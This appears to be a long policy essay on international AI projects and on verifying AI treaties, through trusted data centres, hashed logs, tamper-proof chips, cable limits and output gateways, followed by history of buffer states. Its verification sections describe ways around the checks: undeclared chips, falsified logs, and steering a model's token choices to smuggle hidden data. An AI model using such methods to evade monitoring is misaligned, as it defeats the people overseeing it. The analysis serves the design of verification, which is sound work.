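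The Blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The list covers people who label their work "machine learning" on Google Scholar, and the count includes a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California. The figure shows how many researchers might have a reason to leave American companies, but not how many would.

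Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project need not match American spending. It could look for better methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and specialise in AI reliable enough for hospitals or governments. That might be a good industrial strategy, but it would not merge any of the leading developers. The project would put little pressure on them if it stayed far behind, and if it reached the frontier, as intended, the United States and China would have a third competitor to worry about.

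| | Forethought | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and eight allies; others may buy in | The US, its allies and companies | Bridge powers, without the US or China |
| Who decides | The US on most matters, with limits on major ones | The US, after consulting | The members; voting rules left open |
| Other frontier projects | Need approval above 10^27 calculations | Lose access to the newest chips | Continue |
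| Offer to outsiders | Profits and access if they stop frontier training | Safety evidence and perhaps inspections | Possible role as research partners |

### Europe's "CERN for AI" in late 2026

The European Union has moved some way towards a pooled AI project. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "CERN for AI" in 2024. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then designed one for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in *Building CERN for AI*. They estimated that it would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, and wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the early members.

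On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg announced a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, a nonprofit laboratory that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, account for €800 million of that over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

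The seven governments are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Even if every chip were as good as an H100, they would amount to about 1 per cent of the American total from October 2025. The laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientists. It favours open science, but its founders have not yet decided how freely others may use its models.

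Other parts of the original idea have gone to separate programmes. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize was up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year (AI Central, *Sovereign Compute*).

The Commission also wants up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres that companies and researchers could use. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives a later timetable, with construction starting in 2027 and operations expected within 18 months.

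None of these programmes calls for companies to stop competing or to merge. President Emmanuel Macron said at the December summit that Europeans could win "this race" and wanted to, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Europe's projects have so little computing power in one place that they are unlikely to make American or Chinese developers hurry, but they also give those developers no reason to slow down.

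### What a lead could buy

The best argument for an American-led bloc is the one Brundage makes for his project, that a big enough lead leaves time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when a merger would create such a lead. Suppose every developer's capability is public and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. Two American companies have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.1, and a Chinese company has 0.7.

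While the Americans compete, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If they merge, their nearest rival is the Chinese company, so their lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent. If pooling chips and staff also raises the merged project's capability to 1.5, the risk falls to 20 per cent.

If a Chinese crash programme raised China's capability to 1.1, the risk would go back up to 60 per cent, and at 1.4 the merger would have achieved nothing. So in this example the merger is worthwhile unless China closes nearly the whole gap. If the Chinese company instead starts in second place, at 1.1, with the other American company behind it, merging the two American companies leaves the lead at 0.1. The merged project can then become safer only by going faster.

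The case for a Western merger depends on who is putting pressure on the leading American company. If the pressure comes mainly from other American companies, a merger removes much of the reason to cut corners, although a domestic law could do the same. If it comes mainly from China, a merger helps only by increasing the West's lead.

The bloc would then have to use that lead to work on safety. Forethought thinks that a pause of even a few months at the right time could be hugely valuable, partly because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research themselves. It would accept reaching AGI earlier in return for the ability to pause. But a government that had paid for the lead to beat China might prefer to keep it. President Trump's response to Amodei's essay does not suggest much interest in slowing down when AGI is close.

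### What an excluded state might do

Belfield argues that a country that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten the project with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The calculation above leaves out such threats, which are the danger Katzke and Futerman emphasise.

Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. A president would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack if allied governments and companies had to take part. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of that information to Beijing, along with edited results of safety tests, without revealing how to build the model.

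This is plausible, but the reassurance depends on whether the allies could stop Washington. In Belfield's design they have no vote, so Beijing would have to trust them to object or walk out. China would also face a larger group of opponents that controlled the supply of advanced chips and used it to keep China behind. Forethought's author accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and counts this as a disadvantage compared with a project run by the United Nations.

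Europe's behaviour is mild evidence that exclusion encourages new competitors. At the December summit, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should therefore invest where dependence was most dangerous. European governments had created the aircraft maker Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly, though they also wanted jobs and exports. If American allies react this way, China is likely to react at least as strongly, because it has more compute and more to fear.

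Forethought proposes sharing the project's benefits to win over outside countries. A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 per cent of shares set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that 10 per cent would be split equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of all shares.

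A 0.9 per cent share is very little to offer a serious competitor. In the earlier joint-project example, the laggard needed 19 per cent of the prize. With the same risks of disaster, 0.9 per cent would satisfy China only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 1.5 per cent. China could buy more, since 23 per cent is for sale, but the United States would control the project. Countries with no realistic hope of building frontier AI would find the offer much more attractive, so it might stop new competitors from appearing but do little about China.

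### Should there be a single Western project?

Merging the Western developers would also put one organisation in charge of what may become the world's most powerful technology. Belfield describes this as going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, argued tentatively against a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

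Competing companies limit one another in useful ways. Customers can leave a company that abuses its position, and an engineer who objects to an order can find similar work elsewhere. A president who wanted to use AI to spy on opponents would need the cooperation of several companies, or of one whose AI was better than its competitors'. With a single project, the president would need to control only one organisation.

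Belfield replies that rising costs will concentrate AI development anyway, and that elected governments would be more accountable than a few company executives. He also proposes oversight by Congress and the courts. Rising costs may eventually concentrate development, but in 2026 several American companies were still building their own frontier models. Governments could also regulate those companies without merging them.

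Forethought proposes dividing control among countries. The treaty would forbid the project from building AI loyal to any one country or person, and allied leaders could shut down data centres or refuse to unlock the weights. A would-be dictator in Washington would face more obstacles than in a purely American project. The plan compares less favourably with having several private companies develop AI, because the treaty would create the single powerful system that these safeguards are meant to control.

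The safeguards also do little for people outside the founding countries. A government would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board, so most of the world would receive some profits but have no say in decisions. The author calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept.

The treaty is meant to be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members got better terms when they renegotiated because the American lead was expected to fade. Allies in an AI project might instead lose influence, since the United States would need their chips and machines less once it had filled its own data centres. They would do better to insist on a strong veto before the first large training run than to wait for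 the permanent treaty.

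## A mutually trusted data centre for checking AI agreements

The United States and China are unlikely to build AI together soon, but they could still agree on limits and use a mutually trusted data centre to check each other's compliance.

### The limits to be checked

One proposed agreement that would need such checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence from being built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, the same limit as MAGIC's, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also restrict research into better training methods.

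Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared building. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

The halt could last for decades, but people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use on the same chips. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. Milder agreements would pose a similar problem for inspectors, who would still need to know which models, data and code a data centre had used.

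### How re-running would work

Training a model and answering a customer's question both consist of basic arithmetic, so a chip's activity does not plainly show which it is doing. Inspectors could find out without new technology by reading the code. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that governments may come to guard this code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. The inspectors need to learn only whether the work was allowed.

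Yonadav Shavit and others have proposed repeating small parts of the work in a trusted data centre. The full procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator logs every job. For a training run, the log includes the data, the settings, the random numbers used and copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
2. The operator immediately sends the other side a hash of each entry. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the entry changes but does not reveal the entry. Devices on the network cables can also hash the traffic, so that a false log would have to match the traffic too.
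3. The inspectors pick segments of the work at random.
4. The operator sends the data for those segments to the trusted data centre, which starts from one checkpoint and repeats the calculations up to the next.
5. The centre compares the results and reports only whether they match and whether the work was permitted.
6. The inspectors add up the chip time they have confirmed and check that too little is left over for a forbidden run.

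The last step is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 calculations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else.

Small gaps in accounting for chip time also matter more at large data centres. At the efficiency assumed above, 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit in under three hours, or 0.03 per cent of a year. If 5 per cent of that centre's annual chip time went unexplained, the operator could have trained a model using about 150 times the limit. Adding up chip time can therefore rule out only very large violations, and the random checks are needed to catch smaller ones.

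### Why build it in a neutral country?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the trusted data centre might need to be newly built in a neutral country, where neither rival would control the building. If it were in Virginia, American agencies could plant a bug or obtain a court order once Chinese model weights arrived. The Americans could also try to falsify checks on their own work. A site in China would give the Chinese government the same opportunities. In a neutral country, both sides could post guards, and neither would command the local police.

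Putting the centre in a neutral country would not be enough to make it trustworthy, as governments learned after buying cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA secretly co-owned. The centre would still be a smaller commitment than moving whole AI data centres abroad, because it would handle only samples of their work. Re-running 1 per cent of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster would take about 1,000 similar chips.

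The samples would still be extremely sensitive. A checkpoint contains all the model's weights, so checking even a few minutes of training could mean sending a complete copy of the model. The country under inspection would find it safest to have the centre on its own soil, but the inspecting country would see that as the easiest place for its rival to cheat. A neutral site is a compromise between these concerns.

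### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose inspectors re-run a fraction q of all segments, and n segments break the rules. Each of those escapes with probability 1 − q, so all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1 per cent and n is 300, the chance that all escape is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the violation.

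| Segments that break the rules | 0.1% re-run | 1% re-run | 10% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

Smaller segments make the same violation much easier to catch. If a segment is ten minutes of the whole centre's work, the three-hour forbidden run on 100,000 chips fills about 17 segments, and re-running 1 per cent of segments catches it 16 per cent of the time. If a segment is one hour of work on a single eight-chip server, the run fills about 35,000 segments, and re-running one in 10,000 catches it 97 per cent of the time. To re-run such a small segment, the centre would need a record of everything that server received from other servers. Devices on the cluster's internal cables might supply that record.

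The formula assumes that the operator commits to its log before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose, that the log covers every chip at all times, and that re-running a bad segment always exposes it. If an operator could disguise half of its bad segments, the 95 per cent chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent.

The test can also raise false alarms, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and a re-run of honest work may not match the original exactly. If one honest segment in 10,000 failed and inspectors checked 10,000 a month, they would make one false accusation a month on average. Loosening the test would reduce false alarms but make cheating harder to detect.

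The checks may not need to be nearly perfect to change rivals' incentives. In the earlier joint-project example, secret defection gave either side a 90 per cent chance of winning, so each wanted 57 per cent of the prize in return for staying in the project. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and early detection turns secret defection into an open race that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. An equal split then satisfies both if the chance of early detection is above about 27 per cent.

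However, detection has to come early. The three-hour run would be over before anyone compared the results. A run 1,000 times larger would take the same centre about four months, which would leave time to respond. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so the chance of detecting that method is the one that matters.

### Chips that nobody declares

The easiest way to cheat is to use chips that the inspectors don't know about. For those chips q is zero, so the chance of detection is zero however many segments break the rules. A government could submit honest records for every declared data centre while training a forbidden model somewhere else.

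Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In about eight months, 1,000 hidden H100s could do as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. A model trained from scratch that way would not beat the best models already in use, but the hidden chips could also be used to train one of those models further. The treaty limits such additional training to 10^23 calculations, which 1,000 H100s could pass in little more than a day.

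Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because new training methods let several small sites train a model together. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, although China is developing its own supply chain. To find chips already sold, investigators would have to combine sales records, data on electricity use, informers and surprise inspections.

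A trusted data centre does not help with this search. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued that intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance if governments made a deal before better technology was ready.

### Backdoors in the trusted machines

The centre also needs chips that both sides trust to be free of backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone who knows about them steal data or change results. Scher and Thiergart point out that both governments would need confidence in every company along the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC and the memory maker Micron. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust American-designed chips, and American officials would distrust Chinese ones. The sides could not simply choose a third design, because different chips may not reproduce the original calculations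 exactly. Open-source security processors exist, but they are far too slow to train AI.

One way around this is to put a small trusted processor next to the untrusted AI chip to monitor or restrict the chip's work. Both sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Engineers call such systems flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs.

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival blocs could design this processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A third country could then trust the device as long as the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might tolerate, for example, a rise in security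 costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

They would also have inspectors take apart one finished device in 1,000. By the same formula, this gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. But a spy might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. Random checks are therefore likely to expose cheating that needs many chips, but unlikely to prevent a single leak.

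### What the checks would reveal

The trusted data centre would give only a yes or no, which would reveal little about a country's progress. This is useful between close rivals because, in the race models, they may become more reckless when they learn each other's capabilities. The MIRI treaty would reveal much more, since members would register the location, type and number of chips in every declared cluster. A rival could then see how much computing power they had and where to attack it. Scher and colleagues consider this vulnerability partly an advantage, because a government may be less tempted to break the treaty if others can easily disable its chips.

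For training between the two limits, the treaty would also require all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would approve each run in person. This is far more intrusive than a yes-or-no answer, but it could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who had seen secrets might live at the data centre with limited contact with home, perhaps until what they knew was out of date. Few engineers would want that job. The 1946 plan predicted the same problem with nuclear inspectors.

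### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six verification methods because any one of them can fail. The working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip records its own activity | Governments may not trust the manufacturer |
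| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters compare power use, for example, with the declared work | Needs trusted clusters to repeat samples |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

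If two independent layers each missed 30 per cent of violations, only 9 per cent would get past both. But the first three layers are not fully independent for detecting a secret site, because none of them works on a chip that lacks the necessary equipment. Finding such a site would depend much more on people and spies. Baker and colleagues consider the personnel layers the most readily available, and expect that states could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

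### Slowing the cables

Scher and Thiergart also describe a check that would need neither a trusted data centre nor access to code. Inspectors would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit how fast data could move between them. The groups have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights during training, but they only need to receive and send text when the model is answering questions.

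In an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1, each group needs to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second during training. Answering text questions takes at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer methods might cut the training figure to 13 megabytes a second, still about 150 times what text answers need. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional faster transfers.

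Inspectors could enforce this limit with cameras and checks on the cables, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in less than two years. However, the limit would interfere with models that produce images or video. It would also miss training in which a model spends most of its time generating examples to learn from, because that looks like ordinary use. This problem is growing because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, is a compute-intensive part of training American frontier models, according to IFP.

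### How soon, and at what cost?

Scher and Thiergart estimated that re-running could take one to five years to develop. They estimated one to three years for adding secure processors to existing chips, and two to five for making new chips with stronger security and installing enough of them. In 2025 Scher and colleagues still expected to wait two to five years for hardware that a hostile state could not easily defeat. They had seen no significant progress since a 2024 estimate.

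Most of the promising technologies had no working prototype by August 2026, according to IFP, which wants American companies to build a pilot data centre and intelligence agencies to try to fool it. RAND estimates that a highly secure American facility for running AI models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million in a larger version. These are the nearest available figures, and a shared centre might cost more because both governments would have to vet every part of it. Even the larger version would cost far less than the $6.6 billion projected for a single leading training run in 2028, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

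### Recording traffic without a trusted processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. This avoids one of the hardest requirements, a processor that both sides trust. An operator could still do secret work inside the cluster, but would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record.

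All traffic would pass through a gateway that removes ways for the operator to hide a message, such as in unused parts of a data packet or in the exact time it is sent. Some packet fields need random values, which neither side can be allowed to choose. Each side would therefore commit to a secret number, both would reveal their numbers, and the gateway would combine the two.

Next, the gateway would hash the contents of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter, an optical fibre device that divides a beam of light, would give the operator an identical copy of everything the inspectors received. The operator could then confirm that no secrets were leaking, and the inspectors could use their own splitters to check that nobody had altered the hashes. Each side would need to trust only its own processors and the physics of the splitters.

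Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a separate facility, which would re-run the work. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, regardless of the amount of traffic.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so an operator could steer those choices to encode a hidden message. Even if inspectors re-run the answers, small rounding differences leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, an operator could smuggle 40 megabits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same result every time would narrow this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released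 some in 2026. The design also places no limit on what an operator could hide in traffic entering the cluster.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in Python but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, which makes the design plausible. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

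The gateway would reduce the need for a neutral site to keep records, because the inspecting country could store the hashes at home and the operator could keep the originals. Countries might still need a neutral site to re-run the samples, but Cankaya and colleagues suggest repeating the work on identical, untrusted chips behind similar taps, or simulating those chips in software. If either method worked, each country could have its own re-running facility and keep its weights at home. Shutting out the inspectors would then warn other countries, much as seizing a nuclear plant would have under the 1946 plan.

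But the taps are useless if data can leave some other way. Inspectors would have to search for hidden radios, signals sent through power lines and messages carried by changes in heat. Without a neutral site, they would be searching a building that belonged to the country they suspected, whereas both sides could search a building in a neutral country on equal terms. That advantage will remain at least until someone builds the gateway and experts try and fail to get a message past it.

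## Buffer states, neutral territories and demilitarised zones

The case for checking AI agreements in a neutral country draws on an older idea that rivals are safer with land between them that neither controls. That land may be a buffer state, which is an independent country between two rivals; a neutral territory, which stays out of other countries' wars; or a demilitarised zone, where the parties have agreed not to keep troops or weapons. These buffer arrangements are meant to make aggression harder to carry out or easier to detect. Some have lasted for generations, but others became a source of conflict between the rivals.

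### Distance and temptation

Suppose an army can advance 40 kilometres a day against light resistance, and its rival needs four days to mobilise. If the two countries share a border, the army can attack before its rival is ready. If a neutral country 200 kilometres deep lies between them, the army needs five days to cross it, which gives the rival time to mobilise. Since neither side then gains by moving first, neither has to keep its whole army on alert.

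A narrow strip gives defenders much less time. The Korean demilitarised zone is about 4 kilometres wide, so an army could cross it in hours. Its main uses are to stop soldiers from clashing by accident and to make an attack unmistakable.

But land that protects both rivals is also worth taking. Say that seizing it is worth v to a rival and costs k in casualties and punishment. If the rival holds back, there is a probability p that the other side takes the land instead, which would cost it L. It does better by seizing the land when v − k is greater than −pL, or

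p > (k − v) / L.

With invented values of 2 for v, 5 for k and 10 for L, a rival takes the land only if it thinks the other side is more than 30 per cent likely to do so. The rivals therefore face a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman see in the AI race. If the country in the middle builds an army that raises the cost of invasion to 9, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. Each rival can also see that invasion has become less attractive to the other, so p should fall.

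However, rivals do not always want the country between them to be strong. Poland adopted a constitution in 1791 that would have given it a more effective government. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country. In 1911 Persia, which lay between Russian and British territory, hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to repair its finances. Russia sent troops and an ultimatum, Britain went along with it, and Persia dismissed him within the year.

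### Do buffer states die more often?

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested whether buffer states are more likely to die, that is, to formally lose control of their foreign policy to another state. Knowt's study notes on the article list 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent.

Fazal used event-history analysis, which estimates the risk that a state dies in a given period if it has survived until then. She found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, after allowing for power, alliances and changes after the Second World War. She argues that this is because each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

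"Significantly" is a statistical term here, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. It does not mean that most buffers died. For example, if being a buffer doubled a state's risk of dying at every moment, and 20 per cent of other states died over the whole period, about 36 per cent of buffers would die.

A country becomes a buffer only if its neighbours are rivals, and rivals start more wars. This selection effect means that buffers might die because they are in violent regions, not because they lie between rivals. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) responded to Fazal by examining territorial routes to state death. A quarrel over land could both make two neighbours rivals and destroy the country between them.

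Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, tested this possibility on a wider set of cases. His data go back to 1810 and, according to Gleditsch's note on the book, include territories that governed themselves without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reports strong support for Fazal's finding and none for the idea that territorial disagreements explain it. Buffer states also lost more of their wars. These results make Fazal's finding more credible, although other features of violent regions could still explain part of it.

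A buffer state may benefit the rivals on either side even if its position is deadly for the buffer itself. The three powers that divided Poland did so without fighting one another. Fazal's result is therefore a warning to any country thinking of standing between two great powers, but it does not show whether a buffer would keep those powers at peace.

The warning applies mostly to the period before 1945. Fazal found that conquest and occupation virtually stopped eliminating states after that year, and in a later book, *State Death*, attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Large conquests have become rarer, but small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Altman has collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*,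 and he thinks that many wars since 1945 began when a government seized some land and misjudged the response. A host state today has less reason to fear that it will cease to exist than that a neighbour will seize one valuable site.

### Do demilitarised zones keep the peace?

In *Peace Time*, Fortna compared a few dozen ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War to estimate the risk that fighting would resume. She allowed for how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was.

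Peace lasted longer after strong agreements, with a markedly lower risk of renewed war. Demilitarised zones helped, as did peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Such measures make a surprise attack harder and give each side a way to find out whether a shot across the line was an accident. Agreements often combine several of these measures, and there are only a few dozen cases, so a precise figure for the effect of demilitarised zones alone would not be very reliable.

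Fortna found that states usually put more effort into agreements when peace is hardest to keep, which makes the agreements look less effective than they are. This counts against the objection that governments sign strong agreements when they have already decided to stop fighting, in which case the agreements themselves would change nothing.

A simple count can make demilitarised zones look harmful even when they prevent wars. Suppose four of ten pairs of bitter enemies go back to war after setting up zones, while only two of ten milder pairs go back to war without them. If seven of the bitter pairs would have fought again without zones, the zones prevented three wars. Fortna's controls are meant to recover that benefit, but they can account only for measurable causes of war, which do not include a leader's private wish for peace.

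The two findings are compatible. A demilitarised zone is usually a strip of land that both sides have agreed to leave empty, often with outsiders watching. A buffer state is a whole country that may lie between two rivals only by geography, with no agreement to protect it. A shared AI facility would be more like the zone, because the rivals would negotiate its rules before it opened. Still, Fortna's evidence comes from armies that had recently fought each other and knew how destructive another war would be, and AI developers have had no comparable experience.

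### Zones as a cover for attack

*The Futility of Buffer Zones in International Politics* (Beehner and Meibauer, 2016) says that buffer zones have "a mixed success rate at best". It counts the Korean zone and the zone on the Golan Heights between Israel and Syria as successes. Among the failures it lists the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that had to stay free of troops after the First World War.

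German troops marched openly into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936, breaking two treaties. Britain and France protested but did not act, and Germany soon began to fortify the border. The 1946 nuclear plan relied on a seizure to warn other countries, but the Rhineland shows that a clear warning is of little use when governments have not decided how to respond.

Beehner and Meibauer's main complaint about buffer zones is that a state can use them to attack. The law on such zones is vague, so a government can send troops across a border and call it defence. They expect this when a state is much stronger than its neighbour, treats the neighbour's land as space for its own army, or is already allowed to cross under an old agreement.

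Turkey met all three conditions when it asked for a zone in northern Syria during the civil war. A 1998 agreement had let its troops chase Kurdish militants up to 5 kilometres into Syria. The government spoke of sheltering refugees, but former Turkish officers told Beehner and Meibauer that the zone's purpose was to legitimise pursuing the militants. Turkey sent its army into northern Syria in August 2016, a few months after their article came out, and fought Kurdish forces there as well as Islamic State.

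A powerful neighbour may keep a buffer state weak on purpose. Pakistan's intelligence services, for example, worked with militias to undermine Afghanistan's government, because an independent Afghanistan might not have let Pakistan's army retreat there in a war with India.

This account is convincing on zones that a strong state imposes on a weak one, but less informative about zones that two comparable powers negotiate. Beehner and Meibauer picked examples instead of sampling all the cases, and they admit that they cannot yet say whether defensive zones do better. A buffer also needs a government on each side that can keep the agreement. The Golan zone, which they counted as a success, has ended since they wrote. It lasted for 50 years, until the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and Israeli troops moved in.

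### What makes a country a good buffer?

Menon and Snyder wrote *Buffer zones* in 2017, when politicians were arguing about whether Ukraine should be a buffer between Russia and the West. They use history to work out when a buffer steadies a region, how the great powers should manage it and when another arrangement would work better. A buffer differs from a sphere of influence, where only one outside power may interfere. The difference can disappear, as it did in 1907 when Britain and Russia agreed on separate spheres in Persia.

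An essay in Boston Review compares several European buffers. Switzerland's mountains, capable army, effective government and strict neutrality made its position self-enforcing, because an invader would have suffered heavy losses for little gain. Finland had a record of fighting hard, and neither side in the Cold War saw enough benefit in disturbing it. Ukraine in 2017 had open terrain, a disorganised army and a corrupt political system, so it looked like an unreliable buffer.

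Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 fits that judgement, but the war that followed fits it less well, because Ukraine's army fought much better than most people had expected. A country deters an invasion only if the invader knows in advance how much resistance it will meet, and the invader's officials may be afraid to report this.

Small countries caught between rivals also have some choice. Efremova (2019), in *Small States in Great Power Politics*, argues that a buffer state can ease the rivalry around it, and that it may balance against one neighbour, join the other, stay neutral or seek protection from a third state. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies partly by playing Britain and France off against each other, though it gave up a good deal of territory.

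### Belgium, 1839 to 1914

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and the other powers worried that France would absorb it. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality. The five powers gave up any claim to annex it or march through it, and Belgium gave up military alliances. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to fight whichever one entered Belgium, and both stayed out.

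By 1914 France had fortified its border with Germany, and the German war plan depended on going round the forts through Belgium. Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war the same day. The guarantee of Belgian neutrality had lasted for 75 years before one of its own guarantors broke it. It did make the attack more damaging for Germany, since it helped to bring a divided British government into the war, but German leaders expected a quick victory and still thought the attack worthwhile. Britain had also not repeated its precise warning of 1870, and it made its position clear only in the last days, when the German plan was already in motion.

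### Austria after 1955

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Austria after the Second World War. In May 1955 they signed a treaty to leave, and in October the Austrian parliament declared permanent neutrality, as Austrian leaders had promised in Moscow that spring. The four powers recognised this neutrality but did not promise to defend it.

Both sides made concessions over Austria. The Soviet Union withdrew from eastern Austria and returned oilfields and factories there in exchange for payment. The Western powers gave up the chance to bring Austria into NATO, which left a belt of neutral territory between NATO's forces in West Germany and those in Italy.

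In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and about 180,000 refugees fled into neighbouring Austria, but the Soviet army stopped at the border. The United States, by contrast, flew military aircraft over Austria without proper permission during the Lebanon crisis of 1958. Austria protested, and its neutrality survived. Warsaw Pact exercises nevertheless included attacks through Austria, so Soviet planners evidently didn't expect to respect Austrian neutrality in a general war.

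Foreign aid also helped rebuild Austria, which received nearly a billion dollars under the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and half a billion more in humanitarian aid, according to Boston Review. By 1955 it had a working government that wanted to be neutral, which the neighbours of Poland and Persia would not have allowed in those countries.

### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, close enough to Stockholm for a naval base on them to be a threat. After the Crimean War, Britain and France made Russia promise in 1856 not to fortify them. Russia built forts there anyway during the First World War. After Finland became independent in 1917, both it and Sweden claimed the islands, whose people speak Swedish. In 1921 the League of Nations gave them to Finland with extensive self-government.

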